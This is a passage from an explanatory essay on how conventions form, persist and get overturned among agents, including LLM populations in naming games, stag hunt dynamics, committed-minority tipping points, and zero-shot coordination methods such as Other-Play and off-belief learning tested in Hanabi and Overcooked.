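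A similar pattern appeared in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Under the usual payoffs, people often defect in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds. The model seems to have reproduced the familiar last-round defection even though the new payoffs gave no reason for it.

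These games differ from naming games, and a model may recall human bargaining without recalling how naming games end. Still, the results make Barrie and Törnberg's worry more plausible, because some models followed a familiar pattern against their own interests. Several other models followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern, so recall isn't the only alternative to reasoning.

SILICA is a single-author preprint, and no independent analyst has checked its results. Bin Tareaf published his analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but he added the shuffled control later and ran it only a few times per model. He switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so R1-Distill was the only model that reasoned at length before answering. That may explain its better performance in the ultimatum game, but one small model isn't enough to establish this. In the naming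 game, shuffling the names made R1-Distill populations settle on E instead of A, so the order of the list partly influenced even this model.

The larger models in the 2025 dispute are out of date as well. Tanaka's experiments in 2026 used GPT-4o, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, from October 2026, reuses response probabilities that the Ashery group had already extracted from four models. No naming-game test of a 2026 frontier model seems to have been published. Such models might follow payoffs more closely, as R1-Distill did in the ultimatum game, but they would probably also recognise the experiment more easily. Testing them with only the usual rewards would not settle the dispute, because reasoning and recall both lead to matching when matching is rewarded.

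## Which convention wins and how easily it is overturned

Strictness protects a convention only against one agent deviating alone, which is why the Llama 3.1 populations could abandon Q for M. To last, a convention may also have to withstand a committed minority or occasional mistakes by several agents at once.

An agent that picks J by mistake usually returns to F at its next turn, so mistakes overturn a convention only if enough of them coincide. Agents committed to J never return to F, so they keep causing mismatches until the others switch to J. A small committed group can therefore overturn a convention that would survive mistakes for a very long time.

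### Higher pay and lower risk

In the F/J game, both conventions give the same payoff, so neither has an advantage. The conventions are less evenly matched in a stag hunt with the following payoffs to the agent.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 4 | 0 |
| Agent picks B | 3 | 3 |

If the partner picks A with probability p, picking A earns 4p on average and picking B always earns 3. A is therefore the better choice only if the agent is more than 75% confident that its partner will also pick A. Matching on A and matching on B are both strict equilibria, because an agent that switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second.

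Agents earn more when everyone plays A than when everyone plays B, but a population can move to B even when a large majority plays A. If 70% of agents play A, it earns 2.8 on average, which is less than B earns, so agents do better by switching to B. Under replicator dynamics, the share playing A grows only if it starts above 75%, so B's basin of attraction covers three quarters of the possible starting shares.

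The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium like B risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more against a partner equally likely to pick either. Against such a partner, A earns 2 and B earns 3. An agent that switches actions while its partner does not loses 1 if both were playing A and 3 if both were playing B. The threshold is the loss from leaving B divided by the sum of the two losses, or 3/(1 + 3) = 75%.

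The risk-dominant convention can also be the one with the higher payoff. If B's payoff were 1 instead of 3, agents would need only 25% confidence to choose A, which would then be both safer and more rewarding. In the F/J game, an agent loses 150 points by leaving either match, so neither letter risk-dominates the other.

### Counting mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studies agents that never stop making mistakes. In its model, a finite group moves towards whichever strategy is currently doing better, while random changes keep disturbing the group. The economist Peyton Young published a similar analysis the same year, in which players know only part of what others did in the past and have no common knowledge.

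Suppose 13 agents play the stag hunt, each against all the other 12 in every round. After each round, an agent switches actions if the other action would have earned more against what the others just did, and otherwise keeps its action. A earns more than B if at least ten of the other 12 picked A, the two earn the same if nine did, and B earns more if eight or fewer did.

If everyone is on A and three agents pick B by mistake, the other ten each still see nine agents on A and have no reason to move. The three see ten on A and return to it. If four agents make the mistake, the other nine each see only eight agents on A, so they switch to B. The four see nine on A, which makes the two actions equally good for them, so they stay on B and the whole group is on B in the next round.

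Leaving B is much harder. It takes ten simultaneous mistakes, because the other three agents won't switch until they each see ten others using A. The table shows the average wait for enough simultaneous mistakes, assuming agents err independently.

| | Mistakes needed | Wait if agents err 10% of the time | Wait if agents err 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave A | 4 | 29 rounds | 150,000 rounds |
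| To leave B | 10 | 47 million rounds | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds |

The group spends nearly all its time on B at either rate, and the imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. When the error rate is low, a tenfold reduction makes leaving A about ten thousand times less likely and leaving B about ten billion times less likely. A convention is stochastically stable if the group still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate approaches zero. Only B is stochastically stable here. Mailath and colleagues prove that in symmetric games with two actions and two equilibria like A and B, the risk-dominant one is stochastically stable.

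This prediction assumes that agents make mistakes equally often under both conventions. If the 13 agents erred 10% of the time on B but only 0.1% of the time on A, they would take 47 million rounds to leave B and 1.4 billion to leave A, so they would spend about 97% of their time on A. Language models may well violate the assumption, because a model can stray from some successful words more often than from others.

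### Whether the switch comes soon enough

A group that starts on A will eventually move to B, but the move may take too long to matter. At an error rate of 1%, the 13 agents take 150,000 rounds on average to switch. A group of 101 needs 26 simultaneous mistakes to switch, which takes about 2 × 10²⁸ rounds on average. For any realistic period, such a group will stay on the convention it started with, and its early history predicts its behaviour better than stochastic stability does.

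The economist Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that the wait can be far shorter if agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 13 agents sit in a ring and each plays only the agents on its left and right. An agent picks A only if both neighbours do, because one out of two is 50%, which is below the 75% threshold. If two adjacent agents pick B by mistake, each keeps picking B because the other does. The agents on either side of the pair each have a neighbour that picks B, so they switch as well. B spreads by one agent at each end in every round and covers the ring in six rounds.

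At an error rate of 1%, two adjacent agents err together about once in 800 rounds, while four agents anywhere in the group err together about once in 150,000. Two adjacent mistakes are still enough in a larger ring, which has more places where they can happen. A change back to A almost never succeeds, because a stretch of agents on A shrinks from both ends.

Ellison's reply works well for the stag hunt, but it depends on one convention being safer than the other. In a ring of agents playing the F/J game, an agent with one neighbour on F and one on J earns 25 points on average whichever letter it plays. It has no reason to switch, so the border between a stretch of F and a stretch of J can stay in place indefinitely.

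Imprecise learning can also shorten the wait for a switch between conventions. If agents only roughly follow their payoffs, one mistake may be enough to start a drift across the threshold. But these agents don't always end on the risk-dominant convention, so risk dominance predicts the outcome less reliably.

### How many committed people it takes

The same count applies to a committed minority, but its members don't need luck to act in the same round. In a group of 13, four agents committed to B would move the other nine from A to B. In the F/J game, where the threshold is 50%, overturning either letter would take seven of the 13. Agents that know what the whole group is doing should therefore never switch to a minority's convention when the two conventions have equal payoffs.

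People abandon a convention much sooner. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group played a naming game for money, in which paired players each typed a name for a pictured face. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, and didn't know the size of the group. Every group quickly settled on a single name.

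The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name. Each of five trials compared a group with less than 25% confederates to one with at least 25%. The smaller minority failed every time, even at 21%, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. Every larger minority won over most of its group, even at 25%. In one trial, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

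The threshold in these groups therefore seems to lie between 21% and 25%, the range that SILICA took as its human benchmark. But there were only ten groups, and chance matters in groups this small. When Centola and colleagues simulated short runs, the tipping point varied between 20% and 30%.

A committed quarter of the group can be enough to overturn a convention because people's memories are short. In the model, people choose the name that would have earned the most against their recent partners. With a memory of about twelve interactions, the model correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices. The chance that at least seven of a person's last twelve partners were committed is 1.4% if 25% of the group is committed, but only 0.5% if 21% is. People who happen to meet such a run switch to the new name and, as in the Claude populations, cause further mismatches for others. Above the tipping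 point, these mismatches lead people to switch faster than others return to the old name.

The model's tipping point is lower for people with shorter memories, but it stays well below 50% even when people remember more than a hundred interactions. For large populations with a memory of twelve interactions, it approaches 24.3%. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal tipping point and say that emotional attachment to an old convention could make it harder to overturn. Adding a bias towards the old name to their model raised the tipping point only slightly.

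A group can also switch conventions without a committed minority. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a large laboratory experiment in which participants' preferences gradually changed while pressure to conform held them to the old norm.

In the human model, people treat both names alike and only count how often they have encountered each. Language models often don't treat the names alike, which may explain why their thresholds varied much more in the experiments by Ashery and colleagues.

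### Group size and the stronger word

Flint et al. studied how this uneven treatment affects which word wins in groups of two to more than 10,000 agents. The agents played with the payoffs of the F/J game and remembered five interactions. They chose between the two words in one of eleven pairs that earlier work had identified as sensitive to bias, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young". All agents in a population ran the same model, either GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen's QwQ-32B.

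Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers extracted each model's policy in advance. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every piece of text that could come next. For each record an agent could have, they read off the logits of the two words and converted them into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ/T)

Here wᵢ is the logit of word i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At the study's temperature of 0.5, if one word's logit is one point higher than the other's, the model picks it 88% of the time. The resulting table has 1,365 entries, one for each possible record of zero to five interactions.

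To check the method, they compared 64 entries for Phi-4 with live answers to the same prompts, collecting 1,000 answers for each. Four entries differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance.

In populations of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" at first, and interaction strengthened this preference. They had no initial preference between "White" and "African" but developed one for "African" through interaction. They initially leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but interaction reversed this, and most populations ended on "gay". Which word won also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Phi-4 and QwQ usually ended on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the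 same preferences.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the group grew. Flint et al. call the word a population favours the strong word and the other the weak word. Above a critical size, every population that reached agreement chose the strong word. Llama's choice between "short" and "tall" was already fully predictable with two agents, while QwQ's choice between "Black" and "White" remained uncertain up to about 10,000 agents.

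Small groups are less predictable because a word that happens to succeed in the first few interactions quickly fills most agents' records. In a large group, these chance successes average out, and the outcome depends on the agents' shared way of responding to mixed records. Results from a small group may therefore not hold for a large one. For example, Llama populations reversed the preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents.

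### Testing whether a word can hold

To explain the behaviour of large groups, Flint et al. use a mean-field equation, which ignores chance and describes an infinitely large population:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose record is k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i will have record k after meeting an agent with record j. The first term subtracts the agents that had record k before interacting, because every interaction updates an agent's record. The sum adds the agents that have record k afterward, including any whose record stayed the same.

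If agents that have seen only J always pick J, a population in which everyone uses J will keep using it. To find out whether the population would recover from a small disturbance, Flint et al. calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the equation. These describe how fast different disturbances grow or shrink. The convention is stable if the largest eigenvalue is negative, because all small disturbances then die out. If it is positive, at least one grows.

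A simpler version of the game, in which agents remember only one round, shows what the eigenvalue measures. Suppose everyone uses J and agents always repeat a letter after a match. If one agent then plays F by mistake, it and its partner both remember a mismatch. Let a be the probability that an agent plays F after playing J against F, and b the probability that it plays F again after playing F against J.

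Nearly everyone these two agents meet will still be using J. If one of them plays F, both agents in that meeting again remember a mismatch. If it plays J, they remember only a match. The largest eigenvalue in this version is a + b − 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it is 0.1, so F spreads. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, it is −0.2, so F dies out. For agents that always copy their partner, a = 1 and b = 0, so the eigenvalue is 0 and a stray letter on average neither spreads nor disappears.

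If everyone uses F instead, the eigenvalue for a stray J is 1 − a − b, which has the opposite sign. So at most one letter can be stable when agents remember only one round. A longer memory allows both to be stable, because an agent can treat one mismatch among several matches as an accident.

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both words were stable in all eleven pairs. For Llama, both were stable in only two pairs, and only the strong word was stable in six others. With "White" and "African", for example, the largest eigenvalue was 0.433 when all agents used "White" and −0.453 when all used "African". In Llama's three remaining pairs, neither word was clearly stable, and large populations choosing between "less" and "more" or between "old" and "young" often failed to agree.

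Lewis's definition requires that a convention have an alternative that everyone would prefer to follow if the others did. The payoffs meet this requirement, because a match on either word earns 100 points, but the Llama agents' behaviour does not. Even if all of them used "White", a few stray uses of "African" would spread until they had abandoned "White", although none of them would gain by the change. "African" therefore has no real alternative in this population and isn't a convention in Lewis's sense.

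Lewis's condition concerns what agents prefer, and these agents might prefer to match but be bad at it. However, an agent here consists of a table of responses, so its preferences have to show in those responses. A table that leads agents away from a word everyone is using is poor evidence that they prefer to match.

GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations pass this test, even though large groups of them are just as predictable. Their agents all start with empty records, which puts them in the basin of attraction of the strong word. If they started with records full of the weak word, they would keep using it. So even if a thousand populations all end on the same word, the other word could also be stable. Testing this requires starting some populations on the other word.

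The stability test covers only small disturbances in populations of identical agents. A word that passes the test can still be replaced if a committed minority is large enough to push the population out of that word's basin of attraction.

### Networks that divide a group

In the experiments so far, except for the ring, any two agents could meet. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks, in which each agent played only three neighbours. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths between all agents, and the other four were more centralised or clustered, with longer paths between groups. Agents chose among ten letters and remembered two, five or ten interactions.

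| | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: matches at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Decentralised: interactions until settled | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered: matches at the end | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Clustered: interactions until settled | 926 | 190 |

A run counted as settled when the number of letters in use stopped changing much, even if several remained. With a memory of ten, the clustered networks settled about three times as fast as the decentralised ones, but into groups using different letters. Agents in a cluster keep meeting the same few partners, so their records soon fill with the local letter. The border in the F/J ring is a simple case of the same effect.

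Agents that linked different parts of a network matched less often than others in all eight networks. They received conflicting evidence from the groups they connected, and with a longer memory they retained more of it.

The study also found that fictitious play, which counts what partners have chosen, predicted the agents' choices better than a rule that favours whatever has earned the most. This is consistent with agents responding to their partners, as a conditional preference requires, but they may only have been following the prompt, which told them to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed.

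Software that decides which agents talk to each other can also divide a group. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, had groups of ten agents choose among ten nonsense labels. When agents met at random and could see a record of past interactions, all five models tested reached full agreement at some point in every run. Without a record of their partners' labels, none of 45 groups ended in agreement, so a shared prior wasn't enough to produce it.

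Agents usually failed to agree when the software paired those whose preferences were already similar. Groups of Qwen2.5-32B never agreed in 126 runs with a record of past interactions, although every agent had a partner in every round. Under random pairing, groups of the same model agreed in all 18 runs. Once two cliques prefer different labels, pairing by similarity keeps them from meeting, so neither sees evidence against its own label.

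More contact doesn't always help agents agree when they run different models. In one mixed population, the agents repeatedly ended up divided by model family, with eight on one label and two on another. Agents running the model Yi often met the others but adopted their labels in only 1.5% to 3% of mismatches, and the others adopted Yi's about as rarely. Groups of only Yi agents ended in agreement in 17 of 18 runs, so Yi had no general difficulty with the game.

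### Agreement that doesn't last

Some groups reach agreement and then lose it without outside pressure. Saab and Abdallah compared Qwen2.5-14B with the larger Qwen2.5-32B in 72 runs each. Groups of both models reached full agreement in every run. The 14B groups later left it in all 72 runs, and none stayed in agreement for all of the last 20 rounds. The 32B groups left it in only three runs, and in all three they had returned to stable agreement by the end.

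The smaller model gives too much weight to the latest interaction. When four records showed one label and the most recent showed another, it favoured the latest label in 68.6% of tests, compared with 2.7% for the larger model. A single stray choice can therefore cause several more. This sensitivity to the latest interaction probably isn't the whole explanation, because groups recovered every time the researchers planted one conflicting record.

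The form of an agent's memory also affects whether a pattern lasts. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two agents running GPT-5.4-mini play a signalling game. The sender used a short string of letters to indicate one of eight objects, and the receiver chose among four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. All agents saw their last 20 rounds, and some could also keep a private notebook, which they rewrote after every round.

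With 27 possible messages, agents succeeded in about 65% of the last 50 rounds with or without a notebook. With 25 messages, agents with notebooks reached 87%. As the number of possible messages grew further, agents without notebooks did worse, because 20 rounds were too few to keep track of a large code. Coordination was fragile with only eight messages for the eight objects, and spare messages generally helped, as spare signals did for Barrett's urn learners.

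Writing more down could also reduce success. Agents that kept their code in a list of ten fixed slots succeeded only 53% of the time by the end. They organised their codes early, but outdated and conflicting entries accumulated because nothing removed them. These comparisons rest on only three runs each, and success varied considerably between runs.

With 27 messages, the agents had their highest success rate, 83%, when the software compiled a public table from successful rounds and showed it to both of them. Talebirad and colleagues don't count this as forming a convention, because the agents could look up the meanings instead of working them out. The agents were also no longer learning independently, since they relied on the shared table for much of their coordination.

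## Coordinating with partners never trained with

The agents in the experiments above mostly kept playing with the partners they had learned with. An agent that leaves its group may meet partners that have learned different conventions, and cross-play measures how much this lowers their scores. Researchers train several pairs in separate runs, usually with the same code but different random starting values. They then pair agents from different runs and compare their scores with those of the original pairs.

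Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula. If J(a, b) is the average score when run a supplies the first player and run b the second, the cross-play score of the two runs is

½[J(a, b) + J(b, a)]

The self-play score of run a is J(a, a). Suppose half of all runs of the F/J game end on F and half on J. Every pair earns 100 points a round in self-play, but two players from different runs match only half the time, so cross-play averages 25. If 90% of runs end on F, cross-play averages 73. The choice of F is equally arbitrary in both cases, so a small drop from self-play to cross-play can mean only that most runs happened to agree.

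A drop in performance with new partners shows that training left a choice open and that separate runs settled on different options, but not that any option was bad. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten simulated cars in 20 separate runs. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A car moved into a group with the opposite rule received less reward, although each rule worked well for the cars that had learned it. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls such choices "arbitrary handshakes".

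Scores can also drop because an unfamiliar partner leads an agent into situations it never encountered in training, where it plays badly whatever its conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) look for a "convention gap" in individual moves because, as they point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, a lower score doesn't show what a convention was or when the agents used it.

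### The lever game

Zero-shot coordination means doing well with an unfamiliar partner without time to adapt. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of several firms that build self-driving cars. The firms can't settle in advance how their cars should behave in every situation, but they could agree on a training method. The problem is to find a method that produces compatible cars even when each firm trains its own.

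In the simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever among the first nine, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, never the tenth, because they can always learn to agree on one of the nine. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever only about one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11. Both would get 0.9 if they pulled the tenth lever.

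The tenth lever is the better choice only if the agents can't tell the other nine apart. People faced with numbered levers might well all choose number 1, just as Schelling's students chose Grand Central as a meeting place. Research on zero-shot coordination usually doesn't let agents rely on the numbering, because two designers might number the levers differently. The agents can then use only the structure of the game.

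Meeting on the tenth lever still satisfies the payoff conditions in Lewis's definition of a convention. An agent that switched levers while its partner didn't would get zero instead of 0.9, and both agents would choose another lever if each expected the other to choose it. But they don't need a shared history to find the tenth lever, because its payoff is unique.

### Other-Play

Other-Play changes self-play so that agents choose the tenth lever. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. In each training episode, every agent then sees the game under its own random relabelling, so the first player's lever 3 may be the second player's lever 7.

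Self-play looks for the policy π with the highest score J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the parts of the two players. Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest average score

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random. A policy that always pulls lever 3 now matches its relabelled partner one time in nine and earns 0.11. The tenth lever keeps its place under every relabelling, so a policy that pulls it earns 0.9. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained this way coordinated on the tenth lever with their training partners and with agents from other runs. The paper also proves that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better by choosing a different method, as long as neither can use labels.

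Other-Play can't help in a single round of the F/J game, because it can only steer agents towards an option that stands out, and neither letter does. Swapping the letters leaves the game unchanged, so a randomly relabelled partner is equally likely to play either one, and every policy averages 25 points.

The main test of these methods is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team must play each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The maximum score is 25, and three misplayed cards end the game, usually with a score of zero.

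Hints are scarce in the card game Hanabi, so teams learn to give them extra meaning. Hu and colleagues examined one pair of self-play agents in which one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other read the same hint as "play your second card". Their self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. Randomly swapping the colours during training raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play average.

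Hu and colleagues also trained some agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable, which accounted for part of the improvement in their best agents. Cross-play scores rose to 17.65 with this training alone and to 22.07 when it was combined with relabelling. Some private codes survived relabelling because swapping colours doesn't affect a rule that treats all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

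Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the cards they had played even if they lost all their lives. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

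### Off-belief learning

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, but some arbitrary codes don't involve a symmetry. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by controlling how agents interpret each other's past moves.

One illustration is a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off, neither of which changes the score, or she can give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. She can also end the game for 1 point. Otherwise, Bob either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5. They share all points.

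Self-play agents learn to use the light to signal cat or dog, and they earn 10. But "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so agents paired from different runs gain 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest, averaging near zero.

In off-belief learning, an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, but expects all future moves to follow the policy it is learning. Suppose the fixed policy chooses at random. If the light is on, Bob treats this as chance and considers a cat and a dog equally likely. A guess would earn zero on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice works out that signalling with the light earns 0.5, ending the game earns 1, and removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier. Separately trained agents all do the same.

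It matters that only past moves are assumed to be random. If Alice expected Bob's next move to be random too, she would have no reason to give up points to show him the pet, and would end the game for 1 point. Agents trained to respond to a wholly random partner did this.

In theory, off-belief learning gives the same policy in every run. The player who moves last chooses based on the payoffs and on beliefs set by the fixed policy, and neither varies between runs. That choice determines the best move for the player before, and so on back to the first move. When several moves are equally good, a little randomness in the learned policy makes them equally likely.

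This policy, called level 1, uses only the literal content of moves. Designers can then repeat the process with level 1 as the fixed policy. A level 2 agent assumes that earlier moves came from a sensible player, so if its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Each further level adds a step of interpretation that follows from the previous level rather than from chance events in a training run.

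The proof requires players to take turns. When they move at the same time, as in the F/J game, *Off-Belief Learning* acknowledges that the method is no better than self-play. Ordering the moves and hiding the first from the second player only makes the result unique. In the F/J game, the second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it has no reason to favour either letter and also chooses at random. In the lever game, it calculates that against a random partner each lever with a reward of 1 has an expected reward of 0.1, while the tenth has 0.09, so it tends to avoid the tenth lever, which is the one Other-Play finds.

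The table gives average two-player Hanabi scores from *Off-Belief Learning*. The "colour" partner is an agent trained to communicate mainly through colour hints, and the "human" partner is a network trained to imitate games from an online platform.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With "colour" partner | With "human" partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
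| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents came from the earlier study and had different network designs, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest. But off-belief learning nearly closes the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, and its level 4 agents score almost twice as much as Other-Play agents when paired with an agent that imitates human players.

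### Training with a variety of partners

A designer can also train an agent to cope with many conventions rather than change the conventions themselves. Most of this work uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the version from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and serve it for 20 points.

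Carroll and colleagues explain why agents trained by self-play can beat human champions at Go but fail to coordinate with partners they never trained with. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that prepares for the strongest reply. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent may aim for 8 points that depend on its partner making the best move, and get 1 when the partner doesn't.

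In one study, self-play agents did very well together but much worse with a model trained to imitate people. Agents trained with a separate model of human play did better than the self-play agents with this imitation model, and usually with real people too, though by a smaller margin. Like the self-play agents, agents trained with a population of similar agents did poorly with the imitation model.

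Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a more varied population. The method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains many self-play pairs separately and saves frozen copies of them at several stages of training. It then trains a new agent to play well with all the copies. The early copies play badly, so the new agent also learns to work with unskilled partners. In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher with new human partners than agents trained by self-play or with a model of people, and people preferred it.

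In the F/J game, if half the frozen partners always play F and half always play J, the agent has to guess in the first round and should then copy whatever its partner played. Training with these partners gives it the behaviour that a conditional preference would produce, which self-play never does. But two agents trained this way can keep swapping letters after a mismatch, because each copies the other's last move.

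The approach also depends on which partners the designer includes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who wants to cook only with tomatoes. The agent had trained with partners that pursued the highest score by making onion soup. It ignored the person's actions and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups.

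*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had 25 people work with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, it was the only agent that scored better with them than an expert human partner did. Only 47% of the situations it met clearly matched a convention from its training. Training on varied conventions may therefore help partly by preparing an agent for unfamiliar situations, even when people use none of those conventions.

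### Results with human-like partners in 2025

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate human play in over 100,000 two-player games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. Anyone can test an agent against these stand-ins in 1,000 games, but can train on only 1,858 of the human two-player games. The table shows the results for two players.

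| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Training with a model of people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning won without using any human games. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than its success in Overcooked would suggest, perhaps because Hanabi has far more possible conventions than a population of 36 training runs can cover. Other-Play had a good median score but a poor mean, so it often worked well but sometimes failed completely.

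The language model DeepSeek-R1 lost all its lives in at least half of its games, even after reading a description of the human conventions. It played only 100 games, and it is now an old model. In three-player games, it outscored every other method tested, though Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of off-belief learning to compare it with.

The stand-ins are only a partial substitute for people. They average 22.76 when paired with each other, and the two-player versions predict 63% of human moves in games they hadn't seen. But they learned from a community that teaches its members shared conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues didn't test them with live players. An agent that scores highly with them can play with an imitation of that community, but beginners might play quite differently.

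### The value of the conventions that agents give up

Agents that avoid arbitrary choices give up some performance. Alice and Bob earn 10 points if they share a code for the light, but only 5 if they remove the barrier. In Hanabi, level 1 agents score about 3 points less in self-play than agents free to develop conventions. A method that rejected every arbitrary choice could not settle which side of the road to drive on, because neither side stands out and the cars must still pick one.

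Whether to use a convention therefore depends on how likely the partner is to share it. If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability r, and otherwise reads it the opposite way, signalling earns 10r − 10(1 − r) = 20r − 10 on average. This is more than the 5 points from removing the barrier only when r is above 75%. Between strangers, r is about 50%, so Alice should remove the barrier. In a group that has used the same code for years, r is close to 100%, and removing the barrier loses about 5 points compared with signalling.

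An agent that is going to join such a group needs to learn its code. Lerer and Peysakhovich, whose cars had learned to drive on different sides, found that very few observations can be enough. Their method trains agents by self-play but adds a reward for agreeing with recorded moves from the group:

total objective = game reward + λ × log-probability of the recorded moves

The weight λ sets how much the recorded moves count. Twenty recorded moves, two from each of the ten cars, were enough for new agents to learn which side of the road to use. Agents trained only to imitate the same 20 moves drove badly because the moves covered too few situations. The new agents learned how to drive through self-play and needed the recorded moves only to choose the side.

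The observations change which basin of attraction the learners start in. In the two-action matching game, two learners end on A if their probabilities of playing A add up to more than 1. A pair that starts at 0.45 each would end on B, but would end on A if observations raised both probabilities to 0.55. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version for learners that take turns choosing their best reply. If moving one player closer to a convention never gives the other a reason to move away from it, starting from the observed moves can only enlarge that convention's basin.

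The records should influence only where learning starts, because a permanent constraint can create new equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who choose between A and B, each earning a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If the designer forces one agent to play A forever, the other four can settle on B, and none of them has a reason to switch. In their main experiments, however, they kept λ, the weight on the records, fixed and did not run into this problem.

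Observations can also lead learners to a convention they wouldn't find without them. In a stag hunt on a grid, ordinary learners never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns nothing until the partner hunts too. Agents given records of hunters often learned to hunt, and then earned more than agents that had trained together without the records.

In another game, a speaker chose among 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the goal, so there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Imitation was enough to train a speaker, which only had to learn three symbols. A listener also had to move to the landmark, and it failed without self-play.

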